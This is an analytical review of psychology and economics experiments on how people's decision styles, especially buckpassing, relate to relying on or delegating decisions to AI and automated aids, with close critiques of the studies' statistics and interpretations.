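Whether the controls belong in the analysis depends on why the groups differ. Average buckpassing scores fell from 5.59 among participants under 18 to 3.03 among those aged 45 to 54, and younger people also looked at the AI's decisions more often. If they looked because they dislike making decisions, controlling for age would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. If they looked because they were more used to chatbots, leaving age out would make buckpassing appear to have an effect it does not have.

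There is another reason to control for age. Filipe and colleagues found that younger and older adults with the same underlying tendency answer three of the six buckpassing items differently. The problem may be worse in a sample that includes twelve-year-olds, who have good reason to let better-informed people decide.

Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. The odds of looking were 1.8 times as high for people who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average as for those who rated it above average, a larger difference than two standard deviations of buckpassing produced. Daniel, unlike Ruth, uses a program because he doesn't know the answer. People with high buckpassing scores tended to rate their knowledge lower, so the uncontrolled coefficient of 0.062 probably partly reflects people who looked because they needed the information.

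The control for trust is the weakest of the four. Before the task, participants said how often they believed conversational AI gives correct information. The researchers reduced the five answers to two groups, with "usually" and "always" in one and the rest in the other. The second group therefore combined 346 people who thought AI was sometimes right with 64 who did not know what it was. If buckpassers also trust AI more, such a rough measure would leave part of the effect of trust in the buckpassing coefficient. The published correlations do not include opinion of AI, so readers cannot use them to check whether buckpassers thought more highly of it. The experiment therefore offers only weak evidence that buckpassing scores have incremental validity over trust.

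Without procrastination scores, Mei and colleagues also cannot rule out that the extra clicks came from procrastinators who wanted a quick answer. They correctly note that leaving out procrastination does not change anyone's buckpassing score, because each subscale has its own items.

The researchers did include hypervigilance in the model, and it correlated with buckpassing at 0.59. Once buckpassing was accounted for, hypervigilance had no relation to looking (coefficient −0.001). This makes it less likely that the buckpassing subscale predicted looking merely because high scorers tend to panic over decisions.

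### Does looking mean passing the buck?

People can look at the AI's decision without intending to hand over their own. The researchers predicted that vigilant people would look more often because they like to gather information, but the data did not support this. Participants in or beyond graduate education had the lowest average buckpassing score of any education group (3.82), yet their odds of looking were 1.9 times those of otherwise similar participants with a high school education or less. These participants probably clicked more often to check an answer than to avoid giving one.

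*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), a paper on how people use AI in everyday choices, makes this distinction explicit. It uses "AI delegation" only for cases in which people adopt an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. Clicking to see an answer about sweet potatoes does not meet that definition. The paper also points out that most studies in this area examine intentions or self-reported use rather than observing reliance in consequential decisions.

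The experiment also had a more direct way to hand over a decision, the button for using the AI's answer, but participants hardly ever pressed it. The researchers suspect that the layout was confusing or that people wanted to keep the final choice. If the second explanation also holds for high scorers, it counts against the idea that they wanted to pass the buck. But the button may not be a good test either. A participant who reads "myth" and then clicks "myth" has followed the AI just as closely as one who presses the button, and an observer cannot tell whether she thought about the answer before clicking.

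The results for reading time are closer to what buckpassing should produce, because a person who only wants someone else to decide has little use for the reasons. Participants with higher buckpassing scores spent less time on explanations. The average was 14.3 seconds, and an increase of two standard deviations in the score was associated with about 2.4 seconds less. Each extra point on vigilance was associated with 0.53 seconds more. However, people who trust the source might also skip the reasons. The result also covers only the 548 participants who opened at least one explanation, and buckpassing scores did not predict who opened them.

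Reported reliance gave the statistically strongest result. With controls for age, education, knowledge and opinion of AI, each additional buckpassing point raised the odds of reporting greater reliance by 9%, and the data are compatible with an increase of 3% to 15%. However, both measures are self-reports, and a person who sees herself as leaning on others may say that she leaned on the AI regardless of what she did. Seven of the questionnaire items also came after the task, and participants who had just consulted the AI repeatedly may have been more willing to agree that they leave decisions to others. The first version of the abstract refers to "relying on AI suggestions", while the journal version, by Mei and colleagues, uses the more accurate "reported reliance on AI".

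### Susceptibility to wrong answers

The researchers also argue that buckpassers are less likely to question what an AI tells them, and so are more susceptible to misinformation. The experiment was well suited to testing this because four of the ten AI answers were wrong. When participants looked at a wrong answer, high scorers judged the statement correctly 45% of the time and low scorers 49%. When they looked at a right answer, high scorers were correct 84% of the time and low scorers 85%.

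The gap of four percentage points is too small to support the claim. It rests on 178 judgements by high scorers and 150 by low scorers, according to the paper's appendix. Even if these were independent, the data would be compatible with high scorers doing anywhere from 15 points worse to 7 points better. Several judgements came from the same people, so the real uncertainty is greater. For the same reason, the experiment also does not show that buckpassers are as good as others at spotting errors.

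Over the whole task, buckpassing scores had no relation to accuracy. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.00, with a range of 0.98 to 1.03. Looking more often could also leave high scorers worse off, since in the same counts they looked at an average of 1.35 of the four wrong answers, compared with 1.08 for low scorers. But they also looked at more of the right answers, 1.92 out of six compared with 1.45.

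Mei and colleagues attribute this to the task being relatively easy. That explanation does not fit the statements on which participants looked at a wrong AI answer, where high and low scorers both did worse than chance. It seems more likely that high scorers looked at only slightly more AI answers than other participants, and that the extra right answers made up for the extra wrong ones. If many high scorers had followed the AI on every statement, their accuracy would have fallen towards 60%.

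### Stress and low confidence

The researchers again use conflict theory to explain why buckpassers would turn to an AI. People who score high on buckpassing tend to find decisions stressful, and seeing an answer may bring them immediate relief. They also tend to have little confidence in their own decisions, which could make them consult ChatGPT when they are unsure.

The experiment measured neither stress nor confidence during the task, so both explanations are conjectures. The stress explanation also fits poorly with the results for hypervigilance. Hypervigilant people are also under stress, and the researchers had predicted that they too would look at the AI's decisions more often, but they did not. The researchers suggest that hypervigilance scores varied too little to reveal an effect, with a standard deviation of 2.61 compared with 3.03 for buckpassing. But the maximum score is 10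 for hypervigilance and 12 for buckpassing, so the two scores varied about equally relative to their possible ranges.

Low confidence fits the data better, since people who rated their knowledge lower looked more often. It also makes the behaviour look less like avoidance, because it is sensible for someone who doubts her own answer to consult a source that may be more accurate, even if she doubts herself more than she should. The researchers could have separated low confidence from avoidance by asking participants how sure they were before each click, since a person who hands over decisions to avoid responsibility should sometimes do so even when she is fairly sure of the answer.

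### Advice to designers

The paper recommends that AI systems wait before giving buckpassers suggestions, so that these users form an opinion first. It cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which people overrelied on the AI less when they had to decide before seeing its suggestion. Mei and colleagues did not test a delay, and its benefit for buckpassers in particular remains unproven.

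Gajos and Mamykina's experiments on nutritional decisions suggest a different approach, which is to give people an explanation without a recommendation. Participants who saw only an explanation made better decisions, as did those who chose first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation, but only the first group learned anything. Leaving out the recommendation might suit buckpassers better than a delay, because it gives them no ready-made answer to adopt. Someone determined not to decide could get round a delay by entering a guess and waiting.

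Treating buckpassers differently requires a way to recognise them. Mei and colleagues suggest measuring how long people spend on explanations, or looking for irregular mouse movements as a sign of decision fatigue. But in their own data, reading time differed by only 2.4 seconds across two standard deviations of buckpassing, while its standard deviation was 10.7 seconds. Participants with below-average knowledge of nutrition took 4.2 seconds longer than those with above-average knowledge, so a program that used reading time to find buckpassers would mostly find fast readers and people who already knew the subject. Decision fatigue is also temporary, and anyone can experience it at the end of a long day.

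The researchers think that long written explanations may put buckpassers off, so their remaining advice is to add audio or let users choose how much detail they get. Length is unlikely to have been the problem in this experiment, since they had asked ChatGPT to keep each answer under four sentences. Giving users the choice might even lead buckpassers to pick the shortest version and check less than before.

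### Replication and higher stakes

Nobody seems to have published a replication, or another study comparing scores on the buckpassing subscale with people's use of AI. The closest earlier work that Mei and colleagues cite is a 2018 experiment by Jugovac, Nunes and Jannach on how people choose with automated recommendations. It compared maximisers, who look for the best option, with satisficers, who settle for one that is good enough, and found no difference in how they used the recommendations. The experiment did not measure buckpassing, but its result is another reason for caution about predicting how people will use a machine from their general decision style.

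A replication would need decisions with real consequences. Participants in the food experiment had no pamphlet to publish and nobody to blame them for a mistake, so they had little responsibility to avoid. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments that varied the stakes but did not measure buckpassing. Participants could decline to answer difficult questions. In one study, those without access to AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could ask an AI almost never did. Paying participants for correct answers did not make them significantly more willing to decline. AI advice still made them much more confident when they were paid, though the increase was smaller than without payment.

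These results suggest that people can use an AI's help to make decisions they would otherwise have avoided. The food experiment could not detect this, because participants had to choose "fact" or "myth" for every statement. It also could not show how higher stakes affect buckpassers. Under conflict theory, they should be keener to hand over a decision when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. If only high scorers consulted the AI more often when the stakes were raised, that would be much stronger evidence of buckpassing than a difference of eight percentage points in a food quiz.

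## A laboratory study of decision styles and reliance on an alarm

In the ChatGPT experiment by Mei and colleagues, people chose whether to see the AI's advice. In *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction* (Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang, 2024), an automated aid displayed a verdict in every round, and participants could act on it or look for themselves. The researchers measured decision styles with the General Decision Making Style inventory, which has no buckpassing subscale but separates two tendencies that buckpassing combines.

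### Seeking advice and putting decisions off

Scott and Bruce introduced the inventory in *Decision-Making Style* (1995). They set out to measure four styles and found a fifth, the spontaneous style, while developing the scale. The current version has 25 items, each with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and each person gets a score for every style. People with a rational style search thoroughly and weigh the alternatives. Those with an intuitive style rely on hunches, and those with a spontaneous style want to get the decision over with.

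The remaining two styles matter most here. People with a dependent style look for advice and direction from others, and people with an avoidant style put decisions off. Sample items in UBC Sauder's *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)* are "I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people" for the dependent style and "I avoid making important decisions until the pressure is on" for the avoidant style.

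The avoidant style covers a buckpasser's reluctance to decide and the dependent style covers turning to others, but neither covers handing the decision over. A manager who asks three colleagues about two applicants before choosing one has a dependent style, and a manager who leaves the applications in a drawer until the last afternoon has an avoidant style, but both make the decision themselves. Ruth would probably score high on both styles, but so would someone who dithers, asks everyone and finally decides alone.

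In *Psychometric Study of Two Decision-Making Measures*, Aluja, Balada and colleagues (2024) compared the inventory with the Melbourne questionnaire in 1,562 Spanish adults. Buckpassing correlated 0.52 with the avoidant style and 0.32 with the dependent style. The published correlations imply that the two styles together account for about 30% of the differences in buckpassing scores, or about 40% after correction for measurement error. The avoidant style correlated more strongly with procrastination (0.60) than with buckpassing. Aluja and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the two questionnaires interchangeably. That may be true for a general measure of how people handle decisions, but the two styles do not cover most of what the buckpassing items measure.

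The avoidant style shares buckpassing's presumed link with stress. UBC Sauder lists a study of military officers by Thunholm in which avoidant scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.61 with levels of the stress hormone cortisol. In another of his studies, officers with higher avoidant scores scored slightly lower on a measure of social desirability (a correlation of −0.15), so the wish to look good may lower avoidant scores a little.

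### Watching for threats

Hidalgo and colleagues recruited 52 university students, who first completed questionnaires on 28 traits and attitudes, including the five decision styles. The students then used a joystick to keep a drifting green circle on a cross-hair while checking sets of four photographs for threats, which were human figures. The aid signalled "danger" or "safe" with a sound and a visual display, and it was sometimes wrong. The students made the final decision, pulling a trigger to report a threat and doing nothing if they thought there was none.

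Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, used a very similar task in the same laboratory. Each round lasted ten seconds. Participants could see either the circle or the photographs, never both, and each switch took half a second. In both studies, good tracking earned up to ten points a round and a correct answer about the threat up to five. Looking at the photographs let participants determine whether there was a threat but left less time for tracking.

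Alarm researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means not acting when there is no alarm. This is narrower than the usual meaning of reliance, which covers both. Hidalgo and colleagues call the "safe" signal silence, although it was audible. They call a response blind if the student gave it without looking at the photographs, and they define three main rates, in which the vertical bar means "given":

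blind compliance = P(report without looking | "danger")

blind reliance = P(no report without looking | "safe")

cross-checking = P(look at the photographs | either signal)

Suppose Ruth takes part in 100 rounds, 30 of which contain a threat, the same proportion Hidalgo and colleagues used. The aid's signals come from *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation from the same laboratory. The aid signals "danger" 52 times, including 28 false alarms, and "safe" 48 times, including six missed threats. Ruth's responses are invented.

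| Ruth's response | After "danger" | After "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the photographs | 32 | 12 |
| Follows the aid without looking | 15 | 36 |
| Goes against the aid without looking | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **52** | **48** |

Her blind compliance is 15/52, or 0.29, and her blind reliance is 36/48, or 0.75. She looked at the photographs in 44 of 100 rounds, so her cross-checking rate is 0.44.

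The zero in the table is realistic. It makes little sense to report a threat one has not seen after a "safe" signal, and Schuler's participants rarely did so. In practice, low blind reliance therefore means that a person often checked after that signal.

### Less blind reliance on silence

Students with higher avoidant or dependent scores showed less blind reliance. The blind reliance rate was lower by 0.045 for each extra avoidant point (p = 0.014) and by 0.046 for each extra dependent point (p = 0.047). A student who scored five points higher on the avoidant subscale, which runs from 5 to 25, would be expected to check about eleven more of the 48 "safe" signals. Students who scored higher on rational style or willingness to take risks also showed less blind reliance. No trait was related to compliance.

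Hidalgo and colleagues interpret the negative coefficient for the avoidant style as meaning that avoidant people agree without checking when an alarm occurs. But the coefficient is for blind reliance, which concerns "safe" signals, and its negative sign means less agreement without checking. The coefficient is more likely to be right than the written interpretation, which also confuses the two signals. The discrepancy matters because avoidant people who let the aid decide would be behaving much like buckpassers.

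They also describe a "strong positive correlation" between rational style and blind reliance, but report a coefficient of −2.351. This may be a t statistic, the number from which researchers calculate a p-value, because a t of −2.351 with 52 participants gives the reported p-value of 0.023. It cannot be a change in the blind reliance rate, which only runs from 0 to 1. If it is a t statistic, the relation is negative, like the others.

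### Could the results be chance?

With 28 traits and a limit of p = 0.05, some results will pass by chance even if no trait has any relation to behaviour. For a single outcome, the expected number is:

28 × 0.05 = 1.4

If the traits were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 76%. Blind reliance had four results below 0.05, more than the 1.4 expected by chance. Four or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time with independent traits, and more often with traits that overlap, as these do.

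Blind reliance was one of five measures of behaviour, two of which were for going against the aid without looking. The researchers also analysed tracking and detection scores. If they tested every trait against all seven outcomes, they ran 196 tests and should have expected about ten p-values below 0.05 by chance. They report four, and they did not correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, for the 28 tests on blind reliance alone, would lower the limit to 0.05/28, or 0.0018, but the smallest p-value in the paper is 0.012.

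The removal of outliers is another reason for doubt. Hidalgo and colleagues excluded participants who lay far from the fitted line or strongly influenced it. This can prevent one inattentive student from producing a false result, but removing people who lie far from the line also makes the rest fit it better, which lowers the p-value. In a sample of 52, two or three exclusions could easily change the p-value for the dependent style from above 0.05 to 0.047.

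The sample is also too small to show how strong the relations are. The p-values imply a correlation of about −0.34 for the avoidant style, but the data are compatible with anything from −0.07 to −0.56. For the dependent style, the implied correlation is about −0.28 and the range is −0.01 to −0.51. Hidalgo and colleagues call their study exploratory and ask for larger samples, though they also suggest that decision styles have more influence than personality on how people use automation.

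Chung and Yang's study casts doubt on that suggestion. They gave 130 people questionnaires on the same 28 traits and grouped them by how their trust in the aid developed over 100 rounds. The largest group, 91 people, adjusted their trust steadily as they saw the aid succeed or fail. Another 25, whom the researchers call disbelievers, trusted it very little throughout, and the trust of the other 14 swung widely. None of the five decision styles differed significantly between the groups.

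The disbelievers looked at the photographs in 78% of rounds, compared with 51% for the largest group. They scored no higher on the avoidant and dependent styles, although they would be expected to if people with those styles check more. On a scale from 1 to 5, the disbelievers averaged 2.88 for the avoidant style and 3.74 for the dependent style, while the largest group averaged 2.97 and 3.75. They did expect less of automation, which is closer to Daniel's reason for using or not using a program than to Ruth's.

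This evidence is indirect, because Chung and Yang grouped people by trust and did not report how decision styles related to checking. They also combined the two signals when they calculated blind following, so they could have missed a modest effect limited to "safe" signals. Still, their results show no sign of the pattern that Hidalgo and colleagues found, and their sample was two and a half times as large.

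### An aid that is always on

If the result is real, it seems to contradict the food experiment, in which people with higher buckpassing scores consulted the AI slightly more. The difference may come from how people get the advice. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes static automation, which is always present, from dynamic automation, which has to be switched on, usually by a person. In the food experiment, people who wanted reassurance could click to see the AI's answer. In the threat task, everyone already had the aid's answer, so people who wanted reassurance had to look at the photographs. The same habit of seeking a second opinion would therefore look like reliance on the AI in the food experiment and doubt about the aid in the threat task.

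This could also explain why traits were related to reliance but not to compliance. With Schuler's set of signals, only 46% of "danger" signals are right, compared with 88% of "safe" signals. Before subtracting the points lost in tracking, checking after "danger" gains up to 2.3 points on average over the best response without checking, while checking after "safe" gains at most 0.6. Nearly everybody therefore has a good reason to check a "danger" signal, so personality can make little difference. A person who keeps checking "safe" signals gains much less and may simply be uneasy about not having looked.

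The explanation fits the dependent style better than the avoidant one. The easiest way to avoid a decision in this task is to do nothing, and doing nothing after a "safe" signal counts as blind reliance. Avoidant students should therefore have shown more of it, but they showed less. Conflict theory suggests one possible answer. It holds that people avoid a decision when they lose hope of finding a good solution, and these students could find the right one by glancing at four photographs. They also had little opportunity to pass the buck, since the aid could not report a threat for them and they lost points for any mistake.

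Few other studies seem to have related these decision styles to the use of automation. *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2021) describes one with 140 senior US executives. Each read that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology, then said how likely they were to invest, how much they would invest and how much input they wanted from AI. Avoidant executives were happy to delegate the decision to the AI, while rational ones were reluctant to give up control. The article warns that some executives may treat the AI's recommendation as insurance in case the investment goes wrong, which would be buckpassing.

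These executives could not settle their decision by looking at a photograph, so they had more reason than the students to want someone else to make it. That would explain why the two studies' results for the avoidant style differed. People with a rational style kept more control in both studies. But the article does not report how strongly decision style was related to delegation. The investment was also imaginary, so the executives would not have to answer for a real loss.

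## Experiments on delegating moral decisions to escape responsibility

The avoidant executives who were happy to leave an investment to an AI may have wanted protection from blame, or they may have thought the AI would make a better decision. Researchers can rarely tell which from a questionnaire, but experiments can help by varying a possible motive, such as the prospect of blame.

It is easy to confuse how responsible people feel after delegating a decision, how much others blame them, and how much blame they expected. After leaving a rejection to the program, Ruth may feel less responsible for it, and her colleagues and the rejected applicant may blame her less. Before she delegates, she may expect less blame, perhaps wrongly. Only the blame or guilt she expects beforehand can explain why she delegates.

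### Passing choices to other people

In 2016, Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham published a series of experiments on when people delegate choices. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes two of them, both about booking a hotel for a business trip. In the first, participants imagined booking a room for themselves or their boss, and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when the room was for the boss, especially when the options were two-star rather than five-star hotels. Across the series, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for somebody else as one for themselves.

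The second experiment separated blame from the feeling of responsibility. Each participant booked from a set of unappealing hotels, either for themselves, for a boss who would know who had chosen, or for a boss who would not. People delegated more when the boss would know, which suggests that they wanted to avoid blame. But they also delegated more for a boss who would never find out than for themselves. According to Steffel, the prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome is enough to make people delegate.

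Participants avoided handing the choice to lower-ranking co-workers, and they avoided delegating at all if they would still be officially responsible. The delegate's expertise did not affect whether they delegated. They did not show the same preference for delaying the decision or flipping a coin, presumably because a coin cannot take the blame. These results fit Ruth's motive much better than Daniel's, since someone who delegates to get a better decision would care about the delegate's expertise and not their rank.

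People also delegate choices that affect only themselves if they might regret them. Steffel and Williams report eight experiments on difficult consumer choices in *Delegating Decisions*. Participants were more inclined to delegate if they expected to be disappointed with the outcome or to regret their own decision, but only expected regret led to delegation directly. Neither the importance of the decision nor the expertise of the person who would take it over made a difference.

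The experiments with machines do not support the prediction that delegating to a machine is about as useful as flipping a coin. That prediction would follow if people delegated only to those who can take responsibility, since nobody can reprimand a program.

### A donation that people could leave to an AI

In the first experiment in *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, could let a $5 donation go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net, or step in and send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. They had 20 seconds, and the first charity got the money if they did nothing. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

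Before choosing, participants could press a button to delegate. Half could delegate to an AI and half to a randomly drawn participant, whose own choice would then count for both. Anyone who delegated would not learn which charity received the money. Of the 400 people who could delegate to the AI, 68 did so (17%), compared with 27 of the 400 who could delegate to a person (7%). This is surprising because people usually tell researchers that they do not want machines to make moral decisions.

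The researchers also varied how unpleasant the decision was. Some participants chose which charity would receive a donation, and others chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy. The hotel experiments suggested that more people would delegate the destruction. When the delegate was a person, the number who delegated rose from 9 to 18 with the harsher wording, though this could be chance (p = 0.077). When the delegate was the AI, the number fell slightly, from 36 to 32. Participants delegated more often if they found the choice difficult.

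The participants' own explanations suggest that the AI was more popular mainly because people expected it to make a better decision. Thirty people gave this reason for delegating to the AI (about 44% of those who did so), compared with one person who delegated to another participant (4%). Similar numbers wanted to hand over responsibility, 13 to the AI and 12 to another participant. The percentages for this motive differ (19% and 44%) because many more people delegated to the AI.

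At face value, then, most of the additional delegators were people like Daniel. However, the researchers had told them nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. It was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves, so it had no special insight into charities. Hüholt and Szech suspect that many people believed in its ability because this gave them a respectable reason to avoid the decision.

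### Raising the stakes

The second experiment tested this suspicion on 894 people in Germany and 3,949 in the United States. (The paper gives 5,639 participants for both experiments together, but its sample sizes add up to 5,643.) The donation was real for half of them, as before, and imaginary for the other half. Afterwards, everyone, including those who could only have delegated to a person, rated the AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5.

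| | AI as delegate | Person as delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated a real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Delegated an imaginary donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| Rating of AI's ability, real donation | 2.81 | 2.47 |
| Rating of AI's ability, imaginary donation | 2.63 | 2.47 |

People again delegated more to the AI than to a person. When the donation was real rather than imaginary, they were more willing to leave the decision to the AI and less willing to leave it to a person. The article states that delegation to the AI was 40% less likely when the donation was imaginary, but the odds were only about 17% lower. The 40% figure comes from comparing that change with the larger, opposite change for human delegates.

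A simple wish to escape responsibility would have made people delegate more often to both humans and AI when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech had not predicted that delegation to humans would fall. They suggest people may feel that if a human is to decide, they should do it themselves. Another possible explanation is that the human delegate was a stranger drawn at random, with no authority over the donation. Steffel's participants also avoided delegates who could not take over responsibility. The experiment therefore does not show that people would choose an AI over a manager or a charity expert.

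The comparison between real and imaginary donations also has a flaw. Participants with an imaginary donation only had to say whether they would delegate, and knew they would not have to pick a charity either way. Those with a real donation could avoid that choice by delegating. Some of the increase in delegation to the AI, which was less than four percentage points, may therefore come from people wanting to save effort. This cannot explain the fall in delegation to humans, because delegating to a person saved just as much effort.

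### Feeling less responsible

Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be, and whether they had a moral obligation to decide. People who delegated gave ratings 0.76 points lower on average than people who decided for themselves. The gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was the AI rather than a person, which Hüholt and Szech interpret as a sign that an AI relieves people of more responsibility.

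Most of that extra gap comes from the people who did not delegate. Those who kept the decision gave ratings 0.16 points higher if the alternative was an AI than if it was a person. The published coefficients therefore imply that people who delegated to the AI gave ratings only 0.08 points lower than people who delegated to a person:

0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08

Turning down an AI may make people more conscious of their responsibility. Alternatively, some people who would have reluctantly decided for themselves if the delegate had been human may have delegated to the AI, leaving those who took the decision most seriously to decide for themselves. Participants chose whether to delegate, so the ratings cannot show that delegating made anyone feel less responsible. As Hüholt and Szech acknowledge, people who want less responsibility may delegate more.

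### Convenient beliefs about the AI's ability

The evidence on beliefs is better, because the researchers assigned people to the four groups at random. Participants who could leave a decision about a real donation to the AI rated its ability at 2.81, compared with 2.63 when the donation was imaginary. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the average was 2.47 whether the donation was real or imaginary. The AI was equally capable in every group, so people seem to have rated it more highly when doing so helped them justify delegating to it. They also rated its capacity for feelings such as compassion slightly higher when the donation was real (1.83 compared with 1.70), but their ratings of its capacity for planning and foresight did not differ.

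The difference of 0.18 points is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole still doubted the AI. They also rated the AI after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have improved their opinion of it to justify their choice. In that case, the belief would help people live with having delegated, but it would not have caused them to delegate. Asking for the rating just before the decision would help to separate these explanations.

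Even so, the finding gives another reason why Ruth might sincerely say she used the program for its accuracy. It may also explain why an AI appeals to people when a coin does not. Neither can be punished, but people can plausibly credit only the AI with better judgement.

People can protect such beliefs by avoiding information that might challenge them. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, in which people saw an AI's decision and could open an explanation of it. Most opened it, but those more motivated to defend their existing views did so less often, particularly when the AI had contradicted their own judgement. The participants had not delegated the decision themselves, so it is unclear whether buckpassers also avoid explanations to defend their views.

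Vague instructions can serve the same purpose as vague beliefs. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researcher Zoe Rahwan describes experiments in which participants could have a machine cheat for them. About 25% cheated when they had to specify the rules it should follow, and over 85% when they could give it a general goal such as maximising profit. They may have wanted the money more than they wanted to avoid deciding, but the result shows that people cheat much more when they can get what they want from a machine without spelling it out.

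### Being blamed less and expecting less blame

Whether a delegator escapes blame depends on how other people judge them. In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, participants read about legislators who left a decision to an administrative agency. They blamed the legislators less than if they had acted directly, even when the agency had no power to change the outcome. Steffel's participants avoided delegating to subordinates because they expected to keep the blame. If the result for legislators also applies to offices, they may have underestimated how much even a powerless delegate would protect them.

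In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects the delegator better than delegating to a person. In a German laboratory, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was a person for some and an algorithm for others, and the researchers matched the algorithm's error rate to that of the people in the room. The participants whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision maker's pay by up to €4, stating in advance what they would do after a success and after a failure.

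After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30 on average, significantly more than the €0.85 received by people in the same group who had used their own answers (p = 0.041). In the group with human delegates, people who had delegated received €0.83 and those who had used their own answers received €0.73, a difference that was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine is a better way to avoid punishment than delegating to a person.

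The published results do not establish this, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not mean that the groups differ significantly. The advantage of delegating was €0.44 with the algorithm and €0.10 with a person. A rough calculation from the published p-values puts the difference between these figures between €0.18 in favour of the human delegate and €0.87 in favour of the algorithm. All the averages were also positive, so the typical participant responded to a failure with a smaller reward rather than a punishment.

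Participants do not seem to have counted on whatever protection the algorithm gave. They delegated to it 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their opinion of their own work predicted their choice much better, as it would for Daniel. Each additional mistake they thought they had made raised the odds of delegating by about 50%. Someone like Ruth may have had little reason to delegate, because participants learned that they could hand over the puzzles only after finishing them.

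Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, come closer to testing what people expect. They had 2,905 participants play five games of trust, fairness or cooperation for money. In some versions, players could leave their decisions to ChatGPT. Depending on the version, their partners either could respond differently to ChatGPT's decisions and human ones or could not tell them apart. Players delegated 38% of their decisions when the partner would know and 41% when the partner would not.

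Someone who wants to blame a machine needs other people to know that the machine decided. If players had mainly wanted a scapegoat, they should have delegated more when others could see that they had done so. Instead they delegated slightly less, which suggests that they expected delegation to count against them. People who knew they were dealing with ChatGPT were indeed less trusting and less cooperative. But players may have been protecting their earnings as much as their reputation.

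The high rate of delegation in both versions may have a more mundane cause. Players had to write a short justification for every decision they made themselves, but none for those they delegated. Delegating therefore saved them writing and perhaps some thought about their reasons. It did not save them from public embarrassment, because they knew the other players would not see the justifications. The requirement was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain why hidden delegation was more common. It could explain a good part of the 38%, but the size of its effect is unknown without a version that required no justification.

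### Sharing responsibility with a machine

People can also use a machine to reduce their responsibility while keeping the decision. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman used a dictator game, in which one person divides $10 between themselves and a recipient who has no say. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment much longer for them. They gave significantly less than participants in a control condition where an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT.

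Participants still decided how much to give, so this was not buckpassing in the strict sense. It was more like asking an assistant to deliver bad news. Participants who assigned more responsibility to ChatGPT were also more likely to involve it. This fits Steffel's finding that people look for a delegate who can take responsibility, and it suggests that some people think an AI can do so.

In other experiments, people assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. The studies described a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake in handling loans, such as discriminating against applicants, without indicating which member had caused it. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility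 between the two. In the last study, participants who imagined being on the team themselves took 56 points if their teammate was an AI and 45 if it was a colleague. Those who judged an employee called Jo gave Jo 64 and 55 points, respectively. The difference was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial information.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to participants' belief that an AI has less freedom to choose its actions than a colleague. This belief statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all four used imaginary cases from a bank. But the effect appeared in all four, including when people had to take responsibility themselves.

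This study and the donation experiment measured different things, so their results need not contradict each other. A slider shows only how people divide responsibility. Someone who thinks a program cannot be responsible for anything must push the slider towards the human, even if she thinks nobody is at fault. Participants in the donation experiment reported how responsible they felt without having to assign the rest to anyone. The situations also differed, since the bank employee worked alongside the AI, while participants in the donation experiment withdrew and never learned the outcome. Ruth's situation is somewhere between the two, because she gives up the choice but stays in the office and has her name on the letter.

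Someone who leaves a decision about an applicant to a program may feel relieved when it rejects the applicant, but then find that her colleagues hold her responsible because they don't think a program can be responsible.

### Agentic loafing

In hospitals, the same conflict has led to a proposal for measuring delegation in whole organisations. In *Agentic Loafing*, Issa, Petani and Glavas (2026) use that term for clinicians deliberately handing decision-making authority to AI without examining what they are handing over. They attribute this to pressure to work fast and meet targets, unclear responsibility, and the authority a recommendation gains from being expressed in numbers. They argue that when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, the clinician can blame the algorithm and accountability disappears, which they call "risk evaporation".

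The evidence is thin for such a strong claim. It consists of 11 podcast episodes of 13 to 50 minutes and eight documents such as white papers. The podcast guests are mostly academics, executives and consultants talking about AI in medicine, and the researchers did not observe any clinician making a decision. One quotation they use to illustrate the authority of numbers is about forecasting growth and being first in a new market. Two coders searched the documents for the three causes already identified from the podcasts. This procedure is much better suited to finding support than exceptions.

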